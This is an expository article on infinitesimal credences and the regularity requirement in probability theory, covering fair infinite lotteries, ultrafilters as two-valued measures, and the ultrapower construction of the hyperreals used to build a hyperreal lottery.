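# Infinitesimal credences: ultrafilter measures, hyperreal probabilities and rational belief

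## Probability zero, possibility and the regularity requirement

An infinitesimal credence is a degree of belief greater than 0 but smaller than 1/n for every natural number n. No real number meets this condition, so standard probability theory, which uses real numbers, cannot represent such credences. The case for adding them starts from the fact that, when there are infinitely many possibilities, the standard theory can give an event that could happen probability 0, the same as an impossible event. For example, a fair coin tossed forever might land heads every time, but the probability that it does is 0. Since the 1930s, philosophers and mathematicians have argued over whether a rational person may have credence 0 in an event that could happen and, if not, which numbers should replace the zeros.

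### Credences and the rules of probability

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 to 1. *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran 2014) lays out the usual model, which starts with a set Ω of all the possibilities the agent has not ruled out with certainty. A proposition is the subset of Ω containing the possibilities in which it is true. Probability theorists call such a subset an "event". Ω itself is the certain event, and the empty set ∅ is the impossible one.

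A function P gives the agent's credence in each event. If she is rational, P is never negative, P(Ω) = 1, and P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B are disjoint, meaning that they cannot both happen. This addition rule is called finite additivity because repeated use extends it to any finite number of disjoint events. It follows that P(∅) = 0, since adding ∅ to an event changes nothing. If A lies inside B, it also follows that P(A) ≤ P(B), because P(B) = P(A) + P(B∖A), where B∖A is the rest of B, and P(B∖A) is not negative.

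The probability of A given B is the share of B's probability that falls within A: P(A|B) = P(A ∩ B)/P(B). An agent who learns B and nothing else should move her credence in A to this value. When P(B) = 0, the ratio is undefined, so the formula does not determine what she should believe after learning B. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek argues that the ratio is not an adequate analysis of conditional probability. He proves that every probability assignment has uncountably many "trouble spots", which are genuine possibilities that get 0, an infinitesimal, a vague value or no value.

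The standard axioms, published by the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov in 1933, also include countable additivity. For an infinite sequence of disjoint events A₁, A₂, A₃, …, this rule requires the probability of their union to equal the limit of P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) as n grows. Wenmackers's survey *Infinitesimal Probabilities* attributes the rule to mathematical convenience, because it made probability a branch of measure theory, the general theory of length, area and volume. Kolmogorov wrote that he was limiting himself "arbitrarily" to models that satisfy it. The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti complained in 1974 that no one had given it a real justification.

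### A lottery, a coin and a dart

Three cases recur throughout the literature.

A fair lottery on the natural numbers has one ticket for each number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Exactly one ticket wins, and all tickets have the same probability of winning. For any n, the probabilities of the first n tickets sum to at most 1, so each ticket has probability at most 1/n.

In the second case a fair coin is tossed once a second forever. To land heads every time, it must land heads on the first n tosses, which has probability 1/2ⁿ, so the probability of heads forever is at most 1/2ⁿ for every n. The same bound holds for every other infinite sequence of heads and tails.

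A dart with an infinitely fine point lands somewhere on the interval from 0 to 1, and its probability of hitting any stretch equals the length of that stretch. For every positive whole number n, the point 0.5 lies inside a stretch of length 1/n, so the probability of hitting exactly 0.5 is below every 1/n.

Easwaran calls events like these minuscule, meaning that they are possible and their probability must be smaller than 1/n for every natural number n. The term applies whether that probability is 0 or infinitesimal.

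Easwaran argues that a theory of rational credence has to cover any agent who gives some credence to an infinite series of coin tosses or a dart with a point of no width, even though nobody will ever toss a coin forever or make such a dart. He also gives a more realistic case. Suppose a scientist's measurements show only that a physical constant lies within some range. For any n, she can find n separate intervals within that range that she regards as about equally likely to contain the true value. No exact value can then get a credence of more than about 1/n.

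Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes*, argue that a sequence with one toss for each natural number is only one way to model the vague idea of a vast number of tosses. In some other models, the number of tosses is an infinite whole number from an enlarged number system. Someone who starts with the natural numbers may therefore have settled part of the dispute without noticing. This is a fair warning about arguments from physics, but it has less force for credences, because an agent can consider the natural-number version and wonder what to believe about it, whether or not it describes anything physical.

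### Why real values force zeros

If infinitely many disjoint events all have the same real probability a, then a = 0. If a were positive, we could choose a whole number n larger than 1/a, and by finite additivity the union of n of these events would have probability na, which is impossible because na is more than 1. This applies to single tickets, exact sequences of tosses and single points on the dart's interval. Besides finite additivity, the proof needs only the Archimedean property of the real numbers, which is that any positive real number added to itself enough times exceeds 1. A positive infinitesimal added to itself any finite number of times stays below 1, so infinitesimals seem to offer a way to give these events positive probability.

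Another possible solution is to assign unequal probabilities, which works for the lottery. If ticket n has probability 1/2ⁿ, every ticket has a positive real probability and the total is 1, although the lottery is no longer fair.

They do not work for the coin or the dart, where the separate outcomes are uncountable, meaning that no list numbered 1, 2, 3, … can contain them all. In any uncountable collection of disjoint events, fewer than 2ⁿ can have a probability above 1/2ⁿ, since the probabilities of 2ⁿ such events would add up to more than 1. So at most one event has a probability above 1/2, at most three have one above 1/4, and so on. Every positive real number is above 1/2ⁿ for some n, so a list of the events above 1/2, then those above 1/4, then those above 1/8, continuing in this way, includes every event with positive probability. The list holds only countably many events, so uncountably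 many are left over, all with probability 0. This is true even if the coin is loaded or the thrower's aim is biased.

No countably additive probability describes the fair lottery. The probability that some ticket wins is 1, and countable additivity requires this to equal the sum of the tickets' probabilities. But that sum is 0 if each ticket has probability 0, and infinite if each has the same positive real probability. The dart does not raise this problem because its interval is a union of uncountably many points, and countable additivity applies only to countable unions.

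One response is to say that a fair lottery on the natural numbers is impossible. This response has a drawback, which Wenmackers attributes to the philosopher of science Kevin Kelly. Under countable additivity, for any probability below 1 there is a finite N such that the winning ticket is at least that likely to be among the first N. The same holds for the position of the first counterexample to a false general law. An agent who tests such a law case by case must therefore expect a counterexample fairly soon, before she has any evidence about where one lies.

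The other response is to drop countable additivity and keep the zeros. A natural candidate for the probability of a set is its limiting share of the first n tickets as n grows, called its natural density. The even numbers get 1/2, the multiples of 10 get 1/10, and each single ticket gets 0. Wenmackers lists several problems with this approach. Some sets have no limiting share, and there are many ways of filling the gaps. The set of all square numbers gets 0, just as a single square does. If one starts from finite lotteries in which the even numbers together are twice as likely to win as the odd ones, each ticket still ends up with 0 in the limit, so one cannot tell from the single-ticket values whether the lottery was fair.

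### Regularity

Regularity is the requirement that only an impossible event gets probability 0. In Easwaran's formulation for credences, a rational agent has credence 0 in a proposition only if it is impossible for her or, equivalently, credence 1 only if it is certain for her. The converse, that impossible propositions get 0, follows from the probability axioms. Strict coherence is an older name for obeying both the axioms and regularity. Hájek uses it this way in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* and argues that the combination is untenable.

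Mancosu and Massas (2023), in *Totality, Regularity, and Cardinality in Probability Theory*, prove that a finitely additive probability is regular exactly when every proper part of an event is strictly less probable than the whole. This form of the requirement is often easier to use. If the probability is regular and A is a proper part of B, then B∖A is not empty and has positive probability, so P(A) < P(B). Conversely, if proper parts are always less probable, then every event other than ∅ has probability above 0, because ∅ is a proper part of it.

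In *Staying Regular?* Hájek treats regularity as the schema "If X is possible, then the probability of X is positive." Both "possible" and "probability" must be specified, and people who argue about regularity have not always specified them in the same way.

"Probability" may mean credence or it may mean chance, a feature of the coin or the dart that does not depend on anyone's opinion. Bottazzi and Katz state regularity for chances, as the claim that every possible outcome has a positive chance. This differs from regularity for credences, since in a deterministic world every chance is 0 or 1, while an agent with limited information still needs credences in between. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* argues against regular chances on the ground that physical laws that are the same at all places and times could not determine them, and makes a separate case against regular credences.

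The American philosopher David Lewis held that an agent who is sure of an event's chance, and has no other relevant evidence, should have a credence equal to that chance. If she knows that the chance of hitting 0.5 is exactly 0, her credence should also be 0, which violates regularity. Someone who accepts both Lewis's principle and regular credences therefore has good reason to want regular chances too. Lewis himself wanted them, and thought that people who say that events with no chance of occurring still happen were "making a rounding error", because the true chance was infinitesimal.

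In *Regularity Reformulated*, Tang sorts versions of the requirement by what they mean by "possible" and objects to each. Abner Shimony, John Kemeny and Rudolf Carnap meant logical possibility, and Lewis meant truth in at least one metaphysically possible world. On either reading it is irrational to be certain that one exists, since one might not have existed. Lewis's reading is also sometimes too lenient. Many philosophers hold that water is H₂O in every metaphysically possible world, so an agent could be certain of it without any evidence. Robert Stalnaker's version uses what is compatible with the agent's knowledge, and Hájek's uses doxastic possibility, which one might take to mean what is compatible with her beliefs. Those requirements are weak, since someone who believes that no asteroid struck the Earth in 400 BCE could give that credence 1 although her evidence is nowhere near conclusive.

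Easwaran's own sense of "doxastic" avoids the asteroid problem because it depends on certainty. A person may believe that no asteroid struck without being certain of it, and a strike then remains possible for her. The dispute over infinitesimal credences uses "possible" in this sense. Certainty here must be more than credence 1, or the regularity requirement would be trivial. In Easwaran's model it is, because the set Ω contains the possibilities the agent has not ruled out, and the function P represents how confident she is about them.

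### From de Finetti's rankings to Skyrms's four demands

De Finetti was the first to impose the requirement, in 1931, when he studied rankings of events by likelihood, without numbers, and required every possible event to rank above the impossible one. He saw that real numbers could not reproduce such rankings. In 1936 he considered infinitesimal probabilities, including a hierarchy of them, but kept to real numbers and gave up countable additivity instead. In 1955 Shimony proposed strict coherence, under which a rational agent never accepts a set of bets that she might lose on and cannot win on. Kemeny published on the same condition that year, and Shimony, Kemeny and the mathematician R. Sherman Lehman between them showed that strict coherence and regularity are equivalent on a finite set of possibilities. Shimony noticed that infinite sets would call for an "infinitesimal" betting rate,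 but dismissed the idea because no positive real number is infinitesimal. Carnap took up the idea in a 1960 draft, but its axioms were inconsistent and it was not published until 1980. By 1969 the logician Abraham Robinson had built the hyperreal numbers, an ordered number system that contains the reals together with infinitesimals and infinite numbers. That year Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg used them to give every non-empty set of points on the dart's interval a positive probability. On their measure the dart is exactly half as likely to hit a rational number below 1/4 as one below 1/2, though both probabilities are infinitesimal. Philosophers mostly learned of this from Lewis and Brian Skyrms, who both recommended infinitesimal credences in 1980, Skyrms in a short appendix and Lewis, as Easwaran remarks, in two quick paragraphs.

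Skyrms's book of that year, as Wenmackers recounts, also set out four things one might demand of a measure. It should be additive, translation invariant (shifting a set does not change its value), defined on every set, and regular. The familiar measures all fail at least one of these demands.

Lebesgue measure, the standard notion of length, is countably additive and translation invariant. But it gives every single point 0, and in 1905 Giuseppe Vitali described a set it cannot measure. In 1923 Stefan Banach extended length to every subset of the interval and kept translation invariance, but he gave up countable additivity, and single points still got 0. A measure that gives probability 1 to a single point is countably additive and defined on every set, but it is neither regular nor translation invariant. Bernstein and Wattenberg's measure is regular, finitely additive and defined on every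 set. Its value for any set that has a length is infinitely close to that length, so translating such a set changes its probability by at most an infinitesimal.

In the lottery, a regular measure cannot be exactly translation invariant. Adding 1 to every ticket number turns the set of all tickets, 1, 2, 3, …, into the set 2, 3, 4, …, which is the same set without ticket 1. Translation invariance requires the two sets to be equally probable, but regularity gives ticket 1 a positive probability, so the second set must be less probable by exactly that amount.

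## An ultrafilter as a probability that takes only the values 0 and 1

Natural density doesn't assign a probability to every set of tickets in a lottery on the natural numbers. Numbers with an odd number of digits make up about nine tenths of the first 1,000 tickets, one tenth of the first 10,000 and nine tenths of the first 100,000, so their share has no limit. Such sets can't simply be left out, because they can be intersections of sets that do have densities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *God's Lottery* gives the example of the odd numbers and the numbers n for which n plus its number of digits is even. Both sets have density 1/2, but their intersection has no density.

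An ultrafilter classifies every set of tickets as either large or small. Giving probability 1 to the large sets and 0 to the small ones yields a finitely additive probability defined on every set. This is an extreme description of anyone's credences, which makes it a good test of how much finite additivity and equal treatment of single tickets require.

### Filters and ultrafilters

A filter on the natural numbers ℕ is a collection of sets that one might count as large. It must obey three laws:

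- **Whole set:** ℕ belongs to the filter and the empty set does not.
- **Supersets:** if A belongs to it, so does every set that contains A.
- **Intersections:** if A and B belong to it, so does A ∩ B.

Under the intersection law, "large" cannot mean "containing most of the tickets". The numbers that leave remainder 0 or 1 on division by 3 have density 2/3, as do those that leave 0 or 2 and those that leave 1 or 2, but no number is in all three sets. The sets of density 1, however, do form a filter.

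The Fréchet filter consists of the sets whose complement is finite. It satisfies all three laws because the complement of ℕ is empty, a bigger set has a smaller complement, and the complement of A ∩ B is the union of two finite sets. But it contains neither the set of even numbers nor the set of odd numbers, because each leaves out infinitely many tickets.

An ultrafilter is a filter that contains, for every set A, either A or its complement. It cannot contain both, since their intersection is empty. For some sets A, the Fréchet filter contains neither A nor its complement, so it is not an ultrafilter.

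If we divide ℕ into finitely many disjoint parts, any given ultrafilter on ℕ contains exactly one of them. It cannot contain two, because it would then contain their intersection, which is empty, and no ultrafilter contains the empty set. If it contained none, it would contain all their complements, and so the intersection of those complements, which is also empty.

For any ticket k, the sets that contain k form an ultrafilter, which is called principal. All other ultrafilters are free. A free ultrafilter contains no finite set. If it did, the rule about parts would require it to contain {k} for some member k of that set, and then every set containing k, which would make it principal. It therefore contains the complement of every finite set, so it extends the Fréchet filter. Conversely, an ultrafilter that extends the Fréchet filter contains no set {k}, so it is free. Some writers call a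 free ultrafilter a "Fréchet ultrafilter".

### From ultrafilter to probability and back

The two-valued measure of an ultrafilter U is the function P with P(A) = 1 if A belongs to U and P(A) = 0 otherwise. By the whole-set law, P(ℕ) = 1 and P(∅) = 0. To check finite additivity, take disjoint sets A and B. There are three cases.

1. Both belong to U. This cannot happen, because A ∩ B = ∅ would then belong to U.
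2. Exactly one belongs to U. Then A ∪ B belongs too, by the superset law, and the equation P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B) reads 1 = 1 + 0.
3. Neither belongs to U. Then both complements belong, and so does their intersection, which is the complement of A ∪ B. So A ∪ B does not belong, and the equation reads 0 = 0 + 0.

Konieczny (2013) proves the converse in detail in *Applications of Ultrafilters in Ergodic Theory and Combinatorial Number Theory*. Take any finitely additive probability P on all sets of natural numbers whose only values are 0 and 1, and let U be the collection of sets with P(A) = 1. Then ℕ is in U and ∅ is not. Any superset of a member of U has probability at least 1, so it is also in U. The probabilities of A and its complement add up to 1, so exactly one of the two sets is in U.

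The last law to check is the intersection law. Suppose P(A) = P(B) = 1. The part of A outside B lies in the complement of B, which has probability 0, so that part also has probability 0. By finite additivity the rest of A, which is A ∩ B, has probability 1. Going from an ultrafilter to its measure and back returns the same ultrafilter, so the two ideas are interchangeable. Konieczny repeats a joke from the blog The n-Category Café that "an ultrafilter is a probability measure for fundamentalists" if probability is degree of belief.

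The measure of a principal ultrafilter gives probability 1 to a single ticket and is countably additive. The measure of a free ultrafilter is not countably additive, because it gives each ticket probability 0 but gives ℕ, the set of all tickets, probability 1. An agent whose credences come from a free ultrafilter will regard each bet in some infinite collection as fair, although together the bets lose her money whichever ticket wins.

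A two-valued measure on all sets of points in the dart's interval also cannot be countably additive unless it gives a single point probability 1. If it is countably additive, one half of the interval has probability 1, then one half of that half, and so on. The points common to all these intervals also have probability 1, because their complement is a countable union of sets with probability 0. But the intervals have at most one point in common, so that point has probability 1. Only sets of an enormously larger size, the "measurable cardinals" of set theory, could carry a countably additive two-valued measure that gives every point 0, and the existence of such sets cannot be proved from the usual axioms.

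### What the agent believes about the lottery

Suppose an agent's credences about the winning ticket are the two-valued measure of a free ultrafilter U. Here, being "sure" of a proposition means having credence 1 in it. This is weaker than certainty in Easwaran's sense, because she has not ruled out any ticket.

She is sure of the answer to every question about the winning number that has finitely many possible answers. For any m, the possible remainders on division by m split the tickets into m parts, and exactly one part belongs to U, so she is sure of the winning number's remainder. The remainder on division by 10^k gives the last k digits, so she is sure of those for every k. She is also sure of the first digit and of whether the number is prime. Yet for each ticket, she is sure that it did not win.

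Her opinions about remainders must be consistent. She cannot be sure both that the winner is odd and that it is a multiple of 4. Šobot (2020), in *Congruence of ultrafilters*, proves that this is the only restriction. An infinite list of remainders fits some ultrafilter exactly when, for every finite part of the list, some natural number has those remainders.

The list may therefore consist entirely of zeros. Any finite collection of divisors has a common multiple, so there is a free ultrafilter whose agent is sure that 2 divides the winner, that 3 divides it, and so on through every whole number. No ticket has this property, since n + 1 does not divide n. Even a complete list of remainders does not determine many of the agent's other opinions. Any given m divides all but finitely many of the factorials 1, 2, 6, 24, 120, …, so two agents might both be sure, for each m, that m divides the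 winner, while one is sure that the winner is a factorial and the other that it is twice a factorial.

Any finite number of her opinions are consistent with each other. The corresponding sets all belong to U, so their intersection does too, and infinitely many tickets make all of those opinions true. Only an infinite collection of her opinions can be impossible to satisfy. For instance, she is sure for each n that the winning number is larger than n, but no natural number is larger than every n.

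Vovk (2026), in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, applies a belief state of this kind to a puzzling remark in Kolmogorov's 1933 book, that an event with probability 0 on a single trial may still occur in a long enough series of trials. If the number of trials is fixed in advance, finite additivity rules this out, because the probability of at least one occurrence is at most a finite sum of zeros. Countable additivity rules it out for an infinite series as well.

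Vovk shows that, when the number of trials is not fixed in advance, finite additivity alone allows an event to have probability 0 at every trial and probability 1 of occurring at some trial. Suppose that the event occurs exactly once, at trial k, and that a free ultrafilter gives the probabilities for k. Then, for every n, the event has probability 0 of occurring at trial n and probability 1 of occurring later. For any fixed number of trials, the predictions are therefore the same as those of someone who thinks the event will never happen.

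### What she can learn

Conditioning on B leaves these credences unchanged if P(B) = 1 and is undefined if P(B) = 0. In the first case, the part of A outside B has probability 0, so P(A|B) = P(A ∩ B)/P(B) = P(A). An agent who is sure that the winner is even therefore keeps the same credences on hearing that it is even, and the formula gives her no credences on hearing that it is odd.

When the organisers announce the result, she learns that a particular ticket has won, but she gave every ticket credence 0. The draw therefore always ends with evidence she cannot condition on. An agent whose credences come from natural density has the same difficulty with the final result, but she can at least learn something before it is announced. If she hears that the winner is even, her credence that it is a multiple of 4 rises from 1/4 to 1/2.

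### Equal zeros do not make a fair lottery

The measure of a free ultrafilter gives every single ticket probability 0, so it treats them all alike. It also gives a probability to every combination of tickets, which *Fair infinite lotteries* (Wenmackers and Horsten, 2010) lists as a separate intuition about lotteries. But it gives 1 to the even numbers and 0 to the odd numbers, or the reverse. Adding 1 to every odd number produces the even numbers from 2 onwards, so the odd numbers and their shift by one place get opposite values. Someone who would bet everything on an even winner does not think the lottery is fair. Wenmackers and Horsten expect each of the two sets to get 1/2, by analogy with finite lotteries.

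It is reasonable to demand that the probabilities in a finite lottery stay the same however the tickets are renumbered, but in an infinite lottery this demand is inconsistent with finite additivity. Some renumbering carries the even numbers onto the multiples of 4, because both sets are infinite and so are their complements. Another carries the even numbers onto the numbers that leave remainder 2 on division by 4. The even numbers are the disjoint union of these two sets, so their probability p would satisfy p = p + p, and p would be 0. A third renumbering swaps the even and odd numbers, so the odd numbers would also get 0, and ℕ would get 0 instead of 1. Wenmackers and Horsten give up the demand that probabilities stay the same under every renumbering.

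Schirokauer and Kadane, in *Uniform Distributions on the Natural Numbers*, compare three more modest ways of being uniform:

- **Remainders:** for every m, each remainder on division by m has probability 1/m.
- **Shifts:** moving a set along by one place does not change its probability.
- **Densities:** every set that has a natural density has that density as its probability.

They prove that each condition is strictly stronger than the one above it. For instance, they describe a set of density 1, where the numbers left out become ever rarer. Every shift-invariant probability gives this set the value 1, but some probability that satisfies the condition on remainders gives it 0. No two-valued measure satisfies even the condition on remainders, because for m = 2 the even numbers would need the value 1/2.

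### Averages of two-valued measures

Two-valued measures can still be averaged to give fairer probabilities. The average of two finitely additive probabilities is also a finitely additive probability, because averaging preserves the addition rule. Let P be the measure of a free ultrafilter, and let P′(A) be the P-probability that the winning number plus 1 lies in A. One of P and P′ gives the even numbers probability 1 and the other gives them 0, so (P + P′)/2 gives 1/2 to the even numbers and 1/2 to the odd ones. Unequal weights that sum to 1 produce any other split.

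A finite average of two-valued measures cannot give every remainder the right probability. In an average of N such measures, each puts all its probability on one remainder on division by N + 1, so at least one of the N + 1 remainders gets 0. Schirokauer and Kadane instead start with P, average the probabilities that W, W + 1, …, W + n − 1 lie in the set A, where W is the winning number, and let n grow. For the even numbers, these probabilities alternate between 1 and 0, so the average tends to 1/2. For the multiples of m, one in every m consecutive probabilities is 1, so the average tends to 1/m.

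Schirokauer and Kadane show that when the average does not converge, one can still assign the remaining values so that the whole probability is finitely additive and shift-invariant. We should expect invariance because shifting A by one place drops one term from the average and adds another, which changes it by at most 1/n.

The averaged probability still depends on the starting ultrafilter U. If U contains the set {15, 150, 1500, …}, then for each fixed k the agent is sure that W + k begins with 1, since adding k cannot change the first digit once W is large enough. Every term in the average is therefore 1, so the averaged probability of a first digit of 1 is 1. If U contains {5, 50, 500, …} instead, that probability is 0. Both averaged probabilities are shift-invariant and give every ticket probability 0.

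A free ultrafilter U can also directly extend natural density to every set of tickets. For a set A, let s(t) be the share of the first t tickets that belong to A. One half of the interval from 0 to 1 contains s(t) for a set of t that belongs to U. So does one half of that half, and so on, and these intervals shrink to a single number, the limit of s(t) along U. Shares of disjoint sets add for every t, so their limits add too. The result is a finitely additive probability on all sets that agrees with natural density wherever the density exists. One can read it as the credence of someone who thinks the lottery is an ordinary fair one with t tickets, and whose beliefs about t are given by the two-valued measure of U.

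Lauwers (2010), in *Purely finitely additive measures are non-constructible objects*, finds that this method can give the set of numbers with first digit 1 any value from 1/9 to 5/9, depending on the ultrafilter. The share of such numbers up to t is exactly 1/9 at t = 9, 99, 999 and so on, and close to 5/9 at t = 199, 1999, 19999 and so on. Nothing in the description of the lottery favours one ultrafilter over another.

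### Free ultrafilters exist, but nobody can exhibit one

Alfred Tarski proved in 1930 that every filter lies inside some ultrafilter. This result, the ultrafilter lemma, implies that free ultrafilters exist, because any ultrafilter containing the Fréchet filter is free. The idea of the proof is to settle one undecided set at a time. Suppose a filter F contains neither A nor its complement. Then every member of F overlaps A, because a member disjoint from A would lie inside A's complement, and the complement would then belong to F. Adding A to F, along with all the sets that the filter laws then require, therefore does not produce the empty set.

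There are uncountably many sets to decide, however, and no rule determines each decision. The proof relies on the axiom of choice, which states that any collection of non-empty sets has a function that picks one member from each. The ultrafilter lemma is strictly weaker than this axiom, but it does not follow from the other axioms of standard set theory, which are compatible with every ultrafilter being principal. Even with the axiom of choice, no explicit definition can be proved to pick out a free ultrafilter. Wenmackers calls free ultrafilters "intangibles", a term she takes from the mathematician Eric Schechter.

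Lauwers proves that any finitely additive probability on all sets of natural numbers that gives each number 0 yields a non-Ramsey set. This is a collection S of infinite sets of numbers such that every infinite set of numbers has some infinite subsets in S and others outside it. In 1977 Adrian Mathias showed that one cannot prove that such a collection exists without some form of the axiom of choice, so the need for choice does not come from restricting the probability's values to 0 and 1.

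The argument is short for a two-valued measure. Given an infinite set A with members a < b < c < d < …, let A* contain all numbers from a up to but not including b, from c up to but not including d, and so on. A belongs to S if A* has probability 1. Removing a, the smallest member of A, changes A* to the set of numbers from b up to c, from d up to the next member, and so on. Apart from the finitely many numbers below a, this new set is the complement of A*, so exactly one of the two has probability 1. Removing a therefore always moves A into S or out of it, so every infinite set has some infinite subsets in S and some outside it. For measures with more values, Lauwers needs an extra step to deal with a probability of exactly 1/2.

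De Finetti's treatment of the fair lottery, which gives each ticket probability zero and assigns a probability to every set of tickets, therefore depends on the axiom of choice as much as an ultrafilter does. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* uses a related result to argue that agents with limited computational powers cannot have merely finitely additive credences.

### No infinitesimals, but a way to make them

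The measure of a free ultrafilter is far from regular. It gives 0 to every single ticket, every finite set, and one of every pair formed by a set and its complement, and no probability can give 0 to both members of such a pair. A two-valued measure is regular only if there is just one possibility. With two or more, some event and its complement are both possible, and one of them gets 0. The measure also has no infinitesimal values, since its only values are 0 and 1. An agent who wants to rank the heads-forever sequence above the impossible event cannot do so with this measure, which gives both 0.

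The ultrafilter U matters for infinitesimal credences because it gives a rule for deciding when two infinite sequences of real numbers represent the same number. Two sequences count as equal when the positions at which they agree form a set in U, and one counts as smaller than the other when the positions at which it is smaller form a set in U. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … is positive everywhere, and for each n it is below 1/n at all but finitely many positions, so it represents a number greater than 0 and smaller than every 1/n.

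The Fréchet filter is enough to make this sequence an infinitesimal, but it leaves other comparisons undecided. The sequences 0, 1, 0, 1, … and 0, 0, 0, … agree at the odd positions and differ at the even ones, and the Fréchet filter contains neither set of positions. A free ultrafilter contains exactly one of these sets, so the alternating sequence equals either 0 or 1, and any two sequences can be compared.

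## Hyperreal numbers and the probabilities built from them

Each hyperreal number is represented by an infinite sequence of real numbers, and two sequences represent the same number if the set of positions where they agree belongs to a free ultrafilter U on the natural numbers. Wenmackers traces this method, the ultrapower construction, to Edwin Hewitt in 1948, more than ten years before Robinson built a calculus on such numbers. The construction yields a fair lottery on the natural numbers in which every ticket has the same positive, infinitesimal probability.

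### Arithmetic with sequences

To add or multiply two hyperreals, we add or multiply their sequences term by term. The result does not depend on which sequences we pick to represent them, because if two sequences for the first number agree on a set S in U, and two sequences for the second agree on a set T in U, then the two sums or products agree at least on S ∩ T, which is also in U.

U also determines the order. For any x and y, ℕ divides into the positions where xₙ < yₙ, those where xₙ = yₙ and those where xₙ > yₙ. U contains exactly one of these three sets, so exactly one of x < y, x = y and x > y holds. A real number r corresponds to the constant sequence (r, r, r, …).

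Let ε be the infinitesimal (1, 1/2, 1/3, …) and let α be (1, 2, 3, …). For any natural number m, every term of α after the m-th exceeds m, so α is infinite. Multiplying ε by α gives (1, 1, 1, …), which is the real number 1, so ε = 1/α. Infinite numbers come in different sizes. For example, √α = (1, √2, √3, …) is infinite, but α is √α times as large as √α, and α² = (1, 4, 9, …) is α times as large as α. So 1/α² is infinitely smaller than 1/α.

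The alternating sequence (1, 0, 1, 0, …) equals 1 if U contains the set of odd numbers and 0 otherwise, even though its terms average 1/2. The Fréchet filter is too weak for division. Under that filter, neither (1, 0, 1, 0, …) nor (0, 1, 0, 1, …) equals 0, but their product is 0 at every position, so we could not divide by either. An ultrafilter makes one of the two equal to 0 and the other equal to 1. In general, if x is not 0, then U contains the set of positions at which xₙ is not 0. The sequence with 1/xₙ at those positions and 0 elsewhere represents 1/x.

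### Rounding to the standard part

A hyperreal is finite if it lies between −m and m for some natural number m. Every finite hyperreal x is infinitely close to exactly one real number, called its standard part. We can find it by repeatedly halving the interval from −m to m and keeping a half that contains x, the same method we used to find the limit of a sequence along U. These halves shrink to a single real number r, and the distance between x and r is smaller than every 1/n. No other real number is infinitely close to x, because two different real numbers are a positive real distance apart.

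The standard part of 1/α is 0, and that of (2α + 1)/α, which equals 2 + 1/α, is 2. Infinite numbers such as α have no standard part. The standard part of a sum or product of two finite hyperreals is the sum or product of their standard parts. Strict inequality is not always preserved, because 0 is smaller than 1/α but both have standard part 0.

### Transfer and its limits

A first-order statement about numbers is one in which "every" and "some" range over numbers, not sets of numbers. The transfer principle is that such a statement holds for the real numbers exactly when its counterpart holds for the hyperreals. For instance, every positive real number has a square root, and so does every positive hyperreal x. The terms of x are positive on a set in U, and the square roots of those terms give a sequence whose square is x. Jerzy Łoś proved in 1955 that any first-order statement is true of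 given hyperreals exactly when it is true of their n-th terms for all n in some set in U.

Transfer is compatible with the existence of infinitesimals, even though the Archimedean property is a first-order law about real and natural numbers and so transfers to the hyperreals. *Infinite Lotteries, Spinners, and the Applicability of Hyperreals* (Bottazzi and Katz 2020) uses this law as its main illustration of transfer. For real numbers, the law says that if 0 < x < y, then nx > y for some natural number n. In the transferred law, n ranges over the hypernatural numbers, which are the hyperreals that sequences of natural numbers represent. If x = 1/α and y = 1/2, the hypernatural number α satisfies the law because α · 1/α = 1, but no ordinary natural number does.

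Laws about all sets of numbers do not transfer. Every non-empty set of natural numbers has a least member, but the set of infinite hypernatural numbers has none, because H − 1 is infinite whenever H is. Every non-empty set of real numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound, but the set of infinitesimals has upper bounds and no least one. Any upper bound b must be positive, and it cannot be infinitesimal, because 2b would then be a larger infinitesimal. So b/2 is not infinitesimal either, and it is a smaller upper bound.

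These laws do hold for a restricted class of sets, the internal ones. Any sequence A₁, A₂, A₃, … of sets of real numbers determines a set of hyperreals. A hyperreal x, represented by the sequence x₁, x₂, x₃, …, belongs to that set when the positions n with xₙ in Aₙ form a set in U. A set of hyperreals is internal if some sequence determines it, and external otherwise. The constant sequence A, A, A, … determines the hyperreal version of A, written ∗A, so ∗ℕ is the set of hypernatural numbers. Similarly, a function is internal if it comes from a sequence of ordinary functions, and external otherwise.

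The sequence {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, … determines the internal set {1, …, α}. This set is hyperfinite, meaning that it is internal and satisfies the first-order laws of finite sets. It has a greatest member, for example, and removing one member leaves α − 1 members. Externally, though, it is uncountable, and it contains all the natural numbers as well as infinite numbers such as α − 3.

The set of infinite hypernatural numbers is external, because it has no least member and every nonempty internal set of hypernatural numbers has one. ℕ is therefore external too, since the complement of an internal set in ∗ℕ is internal. So ℕ is a subset of {1, …, α} that has no hypernatural number of elements, which distinguishes a lottery on ℕ from a lottery on {1, …, α}.

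### The hyperreal lottery

In the fair lottery on ℕ, any set A of tickets contains some fraction of the tickets 1 to n, for each n. The natural density of A is the ordinary limit of these fractions. Wenmackers and Horsten instead define P(A) as the hyperreal number represented by the whole sequence of fractions. Equivalently, the number of members of A among 1 to n, taken as a sequence in n, represents a hypernatural number called the numerosity of A. The numerosity of ℕ is α, represented by (1, 2, 3, …), and P(A) is the numerosity of A divided by α.

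In the table, ⌊x⌋ is the largest whole number that is not larger than x.

| Event | Count among 1 to n, for large n | Probability | Standard part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 7 wins | 1 | 1/α | 0 |
| One of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 wins | 6 | 6/α | 0 |
| A perfect square wins | ⌊√n⌋ | ⌊√α⌋/α | 0 |
| An even ticket wins | n/2 for even n, (n − 1)/2 for odd n | 1/2 or (1 − 1/α)/2 | 1/2 |
| Any ticket but the first wins | n − 1 | 1 − 1/α | 1 |

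The counts for ticket 7 are six zeros followed by ones. They differ from (1, 1, 1, …) at only six positions, so the numerosity is 1.

The probability that a perfect square wins is at most 1/√α, so it is infinitesimal. But it is ⌊√α⌋ times the probability of a single ticket, and ⌊√α⌋ is infinite, so an agent with these credences is infinitely more confident that some perfect square will win than that ticket 9 will. She is also infinitely more confident that a prime will win than that a perfect square will. The first 1,000 numbers include 168 primes and 31 squares, and the ratio of primes to squares grows without limit as more numbers are counted. All three events have natural density 0.

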